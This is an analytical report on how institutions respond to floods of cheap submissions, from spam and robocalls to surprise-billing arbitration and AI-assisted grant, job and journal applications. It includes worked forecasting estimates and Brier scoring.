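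By 2008 blocklists were very fast. That spring, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Of the 40,864 machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist. Among machines listed only after the researchers saw them receive spamming orders, the median delay was 1.5 hours. But Storm also sent messages that tricked people into installing its software, and the researchers estimated that these could recruit 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

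Blocklists and content filters didn't stop spammers from writing any address they liked in the "From" line. Between 2006 and 2012 engineers published three standards to address this. SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as example.com, list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC lets the owner specify what a receiving server should do when neither check matches the address the reader sees. All three were voluntary, so a server that rejected unauthenticated mail would have lost a lot of genuine mail.

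The largest mail providers made authentication compulsory for heavy senders. On 3 October 2023 Google announced rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (Kumaran 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). From February 2024 these senders had to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Google first returned temporary errors, and in April 2024 it began rejecting mail that broke the authentication rules. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the threshold once counts as a bulk sender permanently, and Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025. The February 2024 rules also covered Yahoo and AOL accounts (Ville de Montréal, *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*). Microsoft followed in mid-2025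 (PowerDMARC, *Gmail Enforcement 2025*).

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, according to tech360.tv. Gmail was already blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, so the drop equals about 18 days of blocked mail. The drop is a better measure of compliance than of spam, because spammers can authenticate domains they own.

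People send an estimated 160 billion spam emails a day, up from about 47 billion in 2004, although spam's share of all email has fallen from 65% to just under half. Google says Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, which would let through at most about 15 million messages a day across all its users. The escalation between spammers and filters therefore no longer affects most readers much, but email providers must permanently filter a growing volume of spam.

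### Charging computation for each message

Dwork and Naor, in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), proposed making senders solve a moderately hard computing problem before a system accepts their message. In Hashcash, a later version, the sender's computer calculates a scrambled code from the recipient's address, the time and a number, and tries different numbers until the code begins with enough zeros. This may take many seconds, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly. The work is barely noticeable for a few emails but takes more computing time than a sender of millions has.

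Laurie and Clayton tried to work out how hard the problem would have to be. They estimated that a typical computer sent about 60 genuine emails a day, excluding mailing lists, and then asked what limit would defeat spammers in two situations.

If spammers bought their own machines, each would cost about $1 a day to run. Advertisers once paid spammers 0.1 cents a message and might do so again. To make spam unprofitable at that price for someone who also wanted a modest wage, the system would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day. If spammers instead controlled a million hijacked machines, the limit would have to be 250 a day to reduce spam to 1% of genuine email. Each puzzle would therefore have to take about 43 seconds under the first limit and 346 seconds under the second.

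| | Spammers buy machines | Spammers hijack a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit per machine | 2,000 messages | 250 messages |
| Computing time per message | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit as a multiple of ordinary use | 33, or 8 if spammers' machines are four times as fast | 4 |
| Genuine customers over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Genuine customers over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

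The last two rows come from the logs of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The hourly rows matter because a spammer's machine can work all night, while many people turn on a computer, send a batch of mail and turn it off. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring every sender to solve a puzzle was not viable, since a puzzle easy enough for legitimate senders with a lot of mail would not stop spam.

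Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed getting round this by demanding computation only for messages that a filter already suspects. A genuine sender whom the filter misjudged would lose some computing time instead of the message. However, the scheme works only as well as the filter does, and spammers with hijacked machines could still do the computation.

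### The charge at which spam stops paying

The Storm researchers also measured what spam earned. They replaced the links in some of Storm's pharmacy advertisements with links to a copy of the shop that stopped working at the checkout, and counted each attempt to pay as a sale. They recorded 28 sales worth $2,731.88 from 347,590,389 messages, or one sale for every 12.4 million.

The charge at which this campaign would stop paying is its revenue divided by the number of messages:

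$2,731.88 ÷ 347,590,389 = $0.0000079

That is $7.86 per million messages. If the shop kept half the money, as the researchers thought likely, the sender would break even if sending cost about $3.93 per million. These are upper limits, because they assume the sender has no other costs.

One campaign is thin evidence, and the researchers warned against applying their rate elsewhere. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) put worldwide spam revenue at about $200 million a year. As a rough check, that works out to $11.70 per million messages at the 2004 volume and $3.40 at today's. The check is not fully independent, since they also relied on researchers who had infiltrated spam networks. Rao and Reiley put the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, about a hundred times what the spammers and their merchants took in.

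At $7.86 per million, a person who sends 60 emails a day would pay 17 cents a year. This looks very different from Laurie and Clayton's result, partly because they assumed that 0.003% of spam messages led to a sale, about 370 times Storm's rate. If a machine costs $1 a day, $0.0000079 buys only 0.7 seconds of computing, so a spammer who had to buy machines would have given up at a puzzle that took far less than 43 seconds.

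However, Storm sent the pharmacy messages from 31,348 hijacked computers rather than buying machines, so this part of Laurie and Clayton's argument holds up. The owners of those computers would have paid for the electricity to solve the puzzles. Even with a 346-second puzzle for each message, the computers could have sent 7.8 million messages a day, compared with about 18 million on the days the campaign ran.

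A monetary charge would have to be well above the break-even point for the same reason. Each hijacked computer sent about 11,000 of the messages, so a charge of $7.86 per million would add nine cents to its owner's bill. At a tenth of a cent per message, the owner would see a charge of about $11 and might investigate, but an ordinary sender would pay $22 a year. Bill Gates proposed email postage in 2004, but it was not adopted. Coyne attributes this to a widespread belief that access should be free.

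A charge deters a sender only if it exceeds the benefit they expect from the message. Charges work against spam because a spammer values each message at a tiny fraction of a cent, while a genuine sender values it much more. People who send submissions to institutions rarely expect so little benefit. At $1 each, the CiviClick emails against the Los Angeles rule on gas appliances would have cost about $20,000, which an industry facing a ban on its products could easily afford, while some residents would not have bothered to pay a dollar to comment. Where a bulk sender gains more from each submission than an ordinary person does, a charge deters ordinary people first.

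### Robocalls since 1991

US law was strict about recorded sales calls long before they became common. Under a 1991 law and its regulations, companies generally need a person's consent before making such calls to a home, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts*. The government added a Do Not Call list in 2003, the FTC banned most commercial robocalls in 2009, and Congress banned fraudulent caller ID the following year. Internet calling then made it cheap to dial millions of numbers from abroad while displaying a false local number. By the first half of 2018, robocalls made up a third of all US calls, according to figures in The American Prospect, and the FTC had brought only 33 cases under its ban.

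In November 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, let carriers block some calls that were almost certainly fake. The next step was caller authentication. The carrier where a call starts uses a digital signature to vouch for the caller's right to use the number, and the carrier at the other end checks the signature. In 2018 the industry set up a body to run the system, and the TRACED Act of December 2019 made the system compulsory, with a main deadline of June 2021 for large carriers.

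Before the TRACED Act passed, Paul Starr, co-founder of The American Prospect, predicted that authentication would do little until every carrier adopted it, because robocallers would move to the carriers that had not. He was roughly right. In December 2025 the FCC reported that robocallers were evading the system through the growing number of internet phone companies with direct access to phone numbers, and it required those companies to certify that they follow the robocall rules (FCC, 2025). Earlier that year, many providers lost their authorisation to sign calls after FCC action, while others gained it, according to the body that runs the system (STI-GA, 2026). In May 2026, about five years after providers began to deploy authentication (Trusty, 2026), the FCC proposed more rules, partly to settle which definitions cover companies that resell phone service (FCC, 2026).

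Robocall volume has hardly changed. YouMail, a call-blocking company, counted about 58 billion robocalls in 2019, or 4.9 billion a month. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Winters, 2025) cites YouMail's count of nearly 5 billion for April 2025, and FCC (2025) cites YouMail's figure of 14.2 calls per person per month for early 2025. These totals include wanted calls such as appointment reminders, so illegal calls could have fallen while the totals stayed flat. Without the law, volume might also have kept rising. Complaints did fall. *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, in In Compliance Magazine, describes the 906,622 informal complaints the FCC received from 2020 to 2024 as a significant decrease, but people may have complained less because they stopped answering.

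There seems to be no good public figure for how many genuine calls carriers block by mistake. Carriers can't be strict, because rejecting every unsigned call would block more than half of all calls. Only 44.4% of calls arrived with a signature in December 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, which attributes the gap to older parts of the network that can't carry signatures. Much of the exclusion probably comes from the people being called. Starr described no longer answering unknown numbers, and no longer calling people who would not recognise his, which shuts out anyone trying to reach a stranger in an emergency.

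### Tests that judge appearance

Captchas rely on tasks that are easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. As software improved, designers made the puzzles harder, which also kept out more people, especially those with poor eyesight. Many public sites still use captchas, including Regulations.gov, the US site for comments on proposed rules, and they still deter the crudest scripts. But an assistant such as a Dot can make a single request for a resident who has asked it to, and a perfect captcha would block that resident too, because software is filling in the form.

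AI-text detectors have a similar problem. Even the best detector is limited by how much machine writing differs statistically from human writing, and developers train language models to write as people do. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 that caught 26% of AI-written text in its own tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. It withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy. The previous section's calculation of filter errors would still apply to a much better detector at a busy office. A correct result is also of little use unless the institution wants the writing itself, as *Clarkesworld* does.

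Disputes may be worse when both sides use AI. The legal writer profhoffman, in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes*, expects consumers' and businesses' bots to fight over contract terms such as "timely" and "reasonable". Neither side can win such an argument for good, and each extra letter costs almost nothing. Profhoffman also argues that this may not last, because AI companies sell computing below its long-run price, and that businesses will keep their bots when prices rise while consumers lose theirs. That could happen with long disputes, but a short complaint letter needs so little computing that even a tenfold price rise would hardly discourage anyone.

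### When escalation settles

Escalation has settled when a restriction keeps the load within capacity without the institution having to add another. A simple model shows when to expect this. A sender gains R from each submission on average and pays a charge of c. The gatekeeper bans the sender after n submissions, and starting again under a new identity costs i. Sending stops paying when:

c + i ÷ n > R

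Spam to Gmail is one example. Receiving servers accepted about 82.7 million of the Storm botnet's pharmacy messages, and each accepted message earned about $0.000033. If a new domain costs $10 and messages are free to send, the domain pays for itself after about 300,000 accepted messages, or two months at 5,000 a day. If Google usually catches a bad domain sooner than that, buying domains for this kind of spam loses money. A hijacked account at a respectable company costs the spammer much less, so spammers have good reason to steal identities instead.

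When a new identity is free, i is zero and bans change nothing. At *Clarkesworld*, for example, suspect stories kept increasing despite thousands of bans. The review site Yelp shut down more than a million accounts in 2025 for breaking its policies, 138% more than in 2024, according to figures that profhoffman quotes. The H-1B lottery is at the other extreme. Since 2024 it has tied each worker's one chance to a passport or travel document. Repeat registrations fell steeply that spring and by another 83% the following spring.

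A test of wording makes senders do a different kind of work, rewriting their submissions to pass. Language models have made that work nearly effortless, so the test lowers R only until senders adjust, and then the gatekeeper needs a new test.

The model assumes a single gatekeeper. Where there are several, senders use the most lenient, which seems to explain much of the difference between email and robocalls. The recipient's mail provider enforces the bulk-sender rules, so a spammer can't avoid Gmail's rules when writing to Gmail users. A robocaller, however, can choose the carrier that vouches for its calls, and regulators have spent years pursuing lax carriers one group at a time.

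| Episode | What a banned sender must replace | Is there a more lenient gatekeeper to use? | Has it settled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B repeat registrations | Nothing that helps, since the limit follows the worker | No | Yes |
| Email to large providers | A domain with a good record, or a hijacked account | No, for a given recipient | Yes for readers, at a continuing cost to providers |
| Robocalls | A phone company willing to carry the calls | Yes | No |
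| *Clarkesworld* | An email address | No | Partly, because the editor still reads suspect stories |

A town records office has the advantage that it alone controls access to its records. But the law may require it to accept requests by post, by email and without a name, which would let requesters avoid any check it adds to its online form. A forecaster should therefore list every route the institution must accept and expect submissions to shift to the one with the weakest check.

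### Whether policy or technology shaped spam

Coyne argues that political choices made spam a permanent part of the internet. Congress had banned unsolicited faxes in 1991, and a court upheld the ban. Congress could have required consent for commercial email, as California did, or let recipients sue, as 26 states did. Instead it chose a weaker opt-out rule and stopped the states from experimenting. Starr similarly calls robocalls a failure of government regulation. The opposing view is that no law could have done much, because sending cost almost nothing and senders could hide their identity or work from abroad. Coyne accepts these difficulties but thinks they explain only part of the failure.

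The phone system is a fair test of the stronger law Coyne would have preferred. From 1991, the United States required consent for recorded sales calls, and people could sue callers who broke the rule. Robocalls still grew to a third of all calls once callers could hide their identities. The European Union required consent for marketing email in 2002, and Europeans still get spam. Such laws restrain identifiable companies, but those companies send little of the worst material.

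Policy probably mattered more for when sender verification became mandatory. Congress required it of phone carriers in 2019, about a decade after robocalls took off. No US law required it for email, and the largest providers imposed it themselves in 2024, some twelve years after the last of the three standards appeared. Congress could have pushed for authentication in 2003, when engineers were already working on it. So Coyne seems right that governments could have shortened the flood, though a stricter CAN-SPAM aimed at senders would probably have failed too. A forecaster should expect little from a new law that punishes anonymous submitters and more from one that makes a portal or platform verify them.

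### The chance of a further restriction

Eight of the episodes so far reached a first restriction, counting the end of curl's payments as one. In at least four of them the same institution added another within two years:

- *Clarkesworld* reopened with a filter less than four weeks after closing.
- curl stopped taking most reports five months after it ended payments.
- DHS raised the H-1B fee a year after it changed the draw.
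- The White House raised its petition threshold again in January 2013, 15 months after the first increase.

The other four are email, robocalls, Washington State's records law and arXiv. Adding one imagined case of each outcome, as with the lags, gives 5 in 10, or 50%. The count may have missed smaller changes in those four, which would raise the estimate. People also remember long fights better than quiet ones, which would lower it.

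A forecaster can then adjust the 50% for the kind of restriction. If the restriction filters by wording or behaviour and a new account is free, doubling the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 gives 67%. If it ties each submission to a verified person or a meaningful payment, and no easier route remains open, halving the odds to 1:2 gives 33%. The factor of two is a judgement, since eight cases are too few to measure it.

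Submitters usually adapt much faster than institutions. Reports to curl resumed as soon as the team returned to HackerOne, and H-1B employers increased their repeat registrations in the same season DHS introduced its certification. A forecaster who sees submissions drop in the first month after a restriction should wait at least one full cycle, such as a hiring season or a comment period, before concluding that the drop will last.

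## Combining the estimates and checking earlier forecasts

A forecast with a closing date needs a single probability. The chance that an institution adopts a restriction by that date is the chance that it faces a surge, multiplied by the chance that it then adopts a restriction in the time left.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose that in early December 2026 a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a surge is already under way at an institution. The question closes on 31 December 2027, about 13 months later. Half of similar institutions had adopted a restriction within 24 months of the surge, which is the median second lag.

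The simplest way to turn that median into a chance for 13 months is to assume a constant hazard. This means that an institution which has not yet acted is equally likely to act in any month. The share that has not acted then halves every 24 months, and after 13 months it is:

0.5^(13/24) = 0.69

So 31% have acted, and the forecast is 0.60 × 0.31 = 19%.

This leaves out surges that have yet to begin. Suppose that, if there is no surge now, there is an even chance that one starts during the 13 months. That adds a 20% chance of a late surge. With about half the period left on average, the chance of a restriction after a late surge is about 17%, which adds 3 points and brings the forecast to 22%.

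If the question is about one specific measure, the forecaster also multiplies by the share of restrictions that take that form. If a third of restrictions at such institutions are fees, the chance of a fee is a third of 19%, or about 6%.

When forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps, each one has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In the invented example of forty agencies that a free website made easier to reach, ten (25%) had a surge and six of those (60%) adopted a restriction. Multiplying 25% by 60% gives the correct 15%. Multiplying 25% by the 15% rate for all agencies would count the chance of a surge twice and give about 4%.

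The next table shows the results of changing the lag and then the reference class. The last four rows use the separate estimates for institutions that can change their own terms and for those that need a rule or a law, adjusted to 13 months. The last two rows also halve the odds for the second and third years, as before.

| Assumption | Restriction within 13 months, given a surge | Forecast with a 60% chance of a surge |
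|---|---|---|
| Median lag of 12 months | 53% | 32% |
| Median lag of 24 months | 31% | 19% |
| Median lag of 36 months | 22% | 13% |
| Can change its own terms, new surge | 74% | 44% |
| Needs a rule or law, new surge | 10% | 6% |
| Needs a rule or law, surge one year old | 15% | 9% |
| Needs a rule or law, surge two years old | 27% | 16% |

Tripling the median lag cuts the forecast from 32% to 13%, while changing the type of institution moves it from 44% to 6%. Finding out who has the power to act is therefore usually more useful than refining the lag estimate.

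### When a constant hazard misleads

If the median time to action is 24 months, a constant hazard implies about a 3% chance of action in every month, including the first. That is too high for a legislature with no bill before it and too low for a magazine editor, who is most likely to act in the first few weeks.

The assumption also fails when a calendar controls the timing. For example, the annual H-1B lottery concentrated the chance of a new rule in a few weeks of each year. In such cases, a forecaster should count the remaining opportunities instead of the months.

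A third problem is that the forecaster may not know which type of institution is involved. Suppose the quick type has a 71% chance of adopting a restriction in the first year, the slow type has a 9% chance, and the two types are equally likely. The first-year forecast is then the average, 40%. If the year passes without a restriction, the chance that the institution is the quick type falls from 50% to 24%, so the forecast for the second year should fall too.

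### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 19% forecast of a restriction scores 0.19² = 0.036 if no restriction comes and 0.81² = 0.656 if one does. A 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because even a sound 19% forecast will score badly about one time in five. Averages over many questions are more useful. Suppose four of ten institutions can change their own terms, and two of those four adopt a restriction.

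| Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for all ten | 0.250 |
| 0% for all ten | 0.200 |
| 19% for all ten | 0.160 |
| 44% for the four that can change their own terms, 6% for the others | 0.104 |

Exaggerating a forecast does not improve its expected score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 19% expects a score of 0.154 by reporting 19% and a worse score of 0.174 by reporting 5%.

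### Bill Gates on spam, 2004

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told the World Economic Forum in Davos, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," according to CBS News' *Gates*. He described puzzles that only a person could solve and others that would take a sender's computer some time to solve. CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* says he was also relying on a way to verify senders and on small payments for email. Spam made up about 60% of email at the time, up from 58% a month earlier, according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*.

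Two years later spam was still common. The blog post *What happened to the promised spam solution* (November 2006) complained that it had got much worse. Spammers were sending through networks of hijacked computers, which got round checks on a sender's address, and varying their text and images to fool filters. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* cites a later Microsoft report that put spam at 97% of all email.

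Whether the forecast failed completely depends on what "solved" means. A Microsoft spokesman told Datamation that spam would fall to a "very manageable level". Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft's Spam Solution Promise* pointed out that people with modern filters already saw much less spam, though it still used a lot of bandwidth. A question about spam's share of email would have resolved no, and if Gates had been 90% sure of a yes, his Brier score would have been 0.81.

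Gates's forecast required engineers to finish the verification standards, mail providers to enforce them, and spammers to fail to get around them. Even at 70% each, the chance of all three was only 34%, and two years was a short time for any of them. Gates was right that sender verification would matter, but it took about twenty years instead of two, and email postage never came into use.

### Surprise medical bills, 2021 to 2026

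The No Surprises Act, which took effect in 2022, stops most US doctors and hospitals outside a patient's insurance network from sending the patient an unexpected bill. The provider and the insurer negotiate a price instead. If they can't agree, either can ask for arbitration, in which each side names a price and the arbitrator must pick one of the two.

The government published its estimate of the number of disputes in October 2021, in an interim rule on the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) website. It had no national data, so it extrapolated from a similar scheme in New York, where arbitrators had decided 396 cases in 2016, 650 in 2017 and 1,014 in 2018. It assumed that New York would stay at 1,000 a year. The state had about 5.8% of the private insurance market, so scaling up gave 17,333 disputes a year nationally. The government called its assumption of a constant caseload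 "likely an overestimate", because surprise bills in New York had been falling.

Air ambulance cases brought the estimate to 22,232, according to MoneyGeek's *Federal Surprise-Billing Arbitration Drew 2.6 Million Disputes in 2025, Far Above Projections*, which uses official data.

| Year | Disputes filed | Multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 679,156 | 31 |
| 2024 | 1,463,872 | 66 |
| 2025 | 2,559,375 | 115 |

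Other sources confirm the size of the error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2023), Congress's auditor, found that the government had expected about 22,000 disputes in 2022 and received nearly 490,000 by June 2023. In *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs*, Hoadley and Watts report another 1.75 million in the first half of 2026.

One mistake was to assume that New York's caseload would stop growing after it had risen by 64% and then 56%. If growth had continued at 56% a year, New York would have had about 6,000 cases in 2022, which scales to 104,000 nationally. Even that would have been far too low, because parties filed more than 330,000 disputes in nearly a year, LaPointe reported in *Independent Dispute Resolution Case Load 14X More Than Expected*.

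A second mistake was to rely on one state when another had newer figures. Texas began a similar scheme in 2020 that covered about 20% of Texans. It received more than 9,000 requests in its first six months, according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *TDI releases preliminary report on new balance billing protections*. At that rate, a scheme covering the 213 million Americans with private insurance would receive about 660,000 disputes a year, close to the number for 2023.

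That match is partly luck. Texas later accounted for more than a third of all federal decisions, so it was a poor guide to a typical state. A forecaster in 2021 could not have known which state to rely on, and averaging the two estimates on a multiplicative scale gives about 107,000. Texas was more useful for showing who files. The Texas Department of Insurance's *SB1264 preliminary report* (2020) noted that three large staffing and billing firms sent about 85% of the requests. Such firms can file in bulk, so the number of disputes depends on whether filing is profitable.

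Hoadley and Watts found that providers won about 85% of disputes in 2025, with a median award of more than four times the usual in-network price. Each side paid a $115 administrative fee, and the loser also paid the arbitrator, who charges $425 to $800 for a single dispute in 2026. With a 15% chance of losing and an arbitrator's fee in the middle of that range, a provider could expect to pay about $207 in fees. Ignoring staff time, filing was therefore worthwhile whenever a win would add more than about $240. In June 2026 the government cut the administrative fee to $15, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). That lowers the threshold to about $125, which should bring in more small claims.

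The government also scaled up from New York's three arbitration firms to forecast about 50 nationally. The 17th joined in September 2026 (LaPointe, 2026, *HHS adds new IDR entity as surprise billing disputes surge*).

### A forecast that did well

Paul Starr correctly predicted that robocallers would get around caller authentication by switching phone companies. Congress made authentication compulsory in 2019, but Americans received about as many robocalls in April 2025 as in an average month of 2019.

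Starr gave no probability, so we can score his forecast only by assuming one. Suppose the question had been whether robocalls in April 2025 would be at least a quarter below the 2019 average. If Starr had said 20%, he would have scored 0.04, while someone who trusted the new law and said 80% would have scored 0.64. He did well because he considered what robocallers would do next.

The companies that warned the US government in 2019 about a flood of H-1B registrations reasoned similarly and were also right. But people tend to remember warnings that came true, so these two cases don't show that warnings are usually right.

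### Common failures and their symptoms

| Failure | Symptom |
|---|---|
| Mistaking volume for strain | Submissions rise, but waiting times and backlogs do not |
| Blaming AI for another cause | The rise began before the tool existed, or followed a new rule, fee or website |
| Mistaking an announcement for enforcement | The measure has no start date, or still needs guidance, software or a vote |
| Assuming that growth will stop | The forecast is flat after several years of increases |
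| Assuming that others will adopt a remedy | Nobody has the power to require it |

The arbitration scheme shows why volume and strain need separate measures. In June 2023, 61% of disputes were unresolved. Hoadley and Watts report that by 2025 arbitrators were closing more cases than they received, and the median decision time had fallen from 96 days in the third quarter of 2024 to 25 days in the last quarter of 2025. The government made filing cheaper, although a forecaster who looked only at the record volume would have expected limits on filing. The insurers and employers who pay the awards bore much of the cost. In the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, strain on government was also modest compared with earlier mass comment campaigns.

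Disputes under the same scheme surged from its opening in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, and high awards explain much of the surge. The number of disputes per half-year grew almost fivefold between early 2023 and late 2025, as chatbots spread, so the growth is easy to blame on AI. AI may have reduced the work of filing since ChatGPT's release, but a forecaster who thinks it is the main cause will watch for new AI products and may miss a change in fees or awards.

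Enforcement can also come long after an announcement. The government proposed new rules for the scheme on 3 November 2023 (Federal Register, *Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Operations* (2023)) and announced the final version almost 31 months later, on 28 May 2026 (CMS (2026)). Several provisions still depended on further guidance or new software, according to Groom Law Group's *CMS announces updates regarding IDR operations and portal* (2026).

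### Signals that should change a forecast

| Signal | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Waiting times pass a legal deadline | Raises the chance of a surge |
| Waiting times fall, or the institution gets money for staff | Lowers the chance of a restriction |
| A fee falls, or a new tool completes the whole procedure | Raises the chance of a surge |
| A successful submission is worth a lot, and a difficult form has kept numbers down | Raises the chance of a surge |
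| A few senders account for most submissions | Makes bans and rate limits more likely |
| The institution publishes a final rule that starts before the closing date | Raises the forecast to about 95%, unless a court is likely to block the rule |
| A bill loses its majority | Returns the forecast to the low starting rate for legislatures |

To decide how far to adjust a forecast, a forecaster can estimate how much more often the signal appears before a restriction than when none follows. If it appears twice as often, the odds of a restriction double, and a forecast of 19% rises to 32%.

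If six months pass without a restriction, the 19% forecast should fall to about 10%, because only seven months remain and the lack of action makes it slightly less likely that there was a surge.

Signals with a common source count only once. If a newspaper reports a backlog and a minister then quotes the newspaper, the forecaster has one piece of evidence for the backlog.

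## Forecasts for job, grant and paper applications

Most employers, research funders and journal editors can change their terms without a legislature's permission. The estimated chance that an institution with that freedom would impose a restriction within a year of a surge was 71%. Several funders and publishers have already imposed limits, so the forecasts for them concern whether those first limits will last, tighten or lapse.

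### How fast applications have grown

Job, grant and paper applications all took less effort to write once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The large job platforms publish little about applications per vacancy. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a 2025 report from LinkedIn that applications had risen 45% in a year. A slow hiring market would also push that number up, because people who stay out of work longer apply for more jobs. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, the average vacancy in the paper's 2023 sample drew 51 bids.

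Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) describes an analysis of 12 research funders, none of them American, whose grant applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. Applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose 142%. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the analysis, say nobody can yet pinpoint how much of this comes from AI.

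The broadest count of journal submissions comes from ScholarOne, software that many journals use to receive manuscripts. Dahl, who runs it, reports 33% more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. In the eight years before September 2024, arXiv's monthly submissions had grown by less than 10% a year.

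| What people send | Period | Growth | Growth per year | Years until the work exceeds capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications on LinkedIn | 2024 to 2025 | 45% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Applications to 12 research funders | 2022 to 2025 | 57% | 16% | 2.7 |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie applications | 2022 to 2025 | 142% | 34% | 1.4 |
| Manuscripts on ScholarOne | Early 2025 to early 2026 | 33% | 33% | 1.4 |
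| Papers sent to arXiv | September 2024 to September 2026 | 96% | 40% | 1.2 |

The last column uses Naito's formula and assumes that capacity starts at 1.5 times the work.

Submissions grew by 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 manuscripts a quarter and by 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Part of that gap is a statistical effect, because a journal that had an unusually quiet quarter in 2025 falls into the smallest group and then appears to grow when it returns to normal. The rest fits the pattern of robocallers moving to the most lenient phone company. Authors rejected by one journal can try a less selective one, and small journals often have part-time editors.

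Journal editors have mostly coped by rejecting more papers without sending them to reviewers. These desk rejections rose 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions rose 43%. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for each acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, which implies that acceptances rose about 17%.

The clearest evidence that AI caused some of the growth comes from the journal *Organization Science*. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes an analysis by Claudine Gartenberg and colleagues, who ran an AI-text detector on the journal's submissions. Total submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. The number of papers with little or no AI text fell, so papers with more of it accounted for all of the rise. The detector classed nearly all papers from before ChatGPT as human-written, so false positives can't explain the result. However, some of the people who used AI would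 have submitted anyway and only changed how they write.

### Whether a cover letter still signals ability

When writing took time, employers could learn something about an applicant from a letter tailored to the job. Two studies of Freelancer.com measured how that signal changed.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs for which workers bid between $30 and $250. They had a language model rate how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and used click data to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a bid $26 lower. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell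 sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then fitted a model to the older data and simulated a market in which written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The simulation is an extreme case, since it removes this information completely and holds everything else about the market fixed.

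Cui and colleagues studied the introduction of the AI tool itself. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a proposal from the job post. They compared workers with and without the button, before and after the launch, across more than 5 million proposals for over 100,000 jobs in two skill categories. Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, so the comparison depends on the assumption that GPT-4's effect had already levelled off.

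The link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations with the employer) then fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which proposals had used it. Employers relied more on the platform's reputation score, whose link with callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the total number of hires or in wages. This is consistent with the simulation's 19% and 14%, which concern who gets the work, but it doesn't support the predicted 5% fall in wages.

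Both studies use the same platform, so they count as one source of evidence about hiring in general. Most employers have no public reputation score for applicants and will probably look at past jobs, degrees and referrals instead. Newcomers lose most, because they have little to show besides the cover letter. Rees and Wilsdon want grant panels to make a similar change, from judging proposals to judging researchers' records, and much of the harm would fall on early-career applicants.

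Freelancer.com also limits bids, but members can pay for a higher limit. In 2023 a free member could submit six a month, a $4.99 plan allowed 50, and an $8.95 plan allowed 100 and included the AI tool, which made it easy to use the extra bids.

### The NIH limit of six applications a year

Since 25 September 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has limited each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, to six applications a year. Renewals, revisions and resubmissions of rejected applications count towards the limit, but training and conference grants do not (Indiana University, 2025). NIH said some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications (UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*). One had submitted more than 40 in a single review round, according to the agency's notice as reported in *NIH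 Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (Almeida, 2026).

The limit affects about 1.3% of applicants, according to Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications*. If 13 in every 1,000 applicants would each send ten applications without the limit, and the other 987 would average 1.5, the total would be about 1,610. Limiting the 13 to six each would remove 52 applications, or 3%. If they would each send 20, the limit would remove about 10%. Both reductions are smaller than the average growth of 16% a year at the 12 funders abroad.

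Legitimate researchers who lose out include heads of large laboratories that depend on many grants. People who join several teams as joint principal investigators also use up their allowance quickly. A scientist who submits three proposals, then revises and resubmits each one after rejection, has used all six applications.

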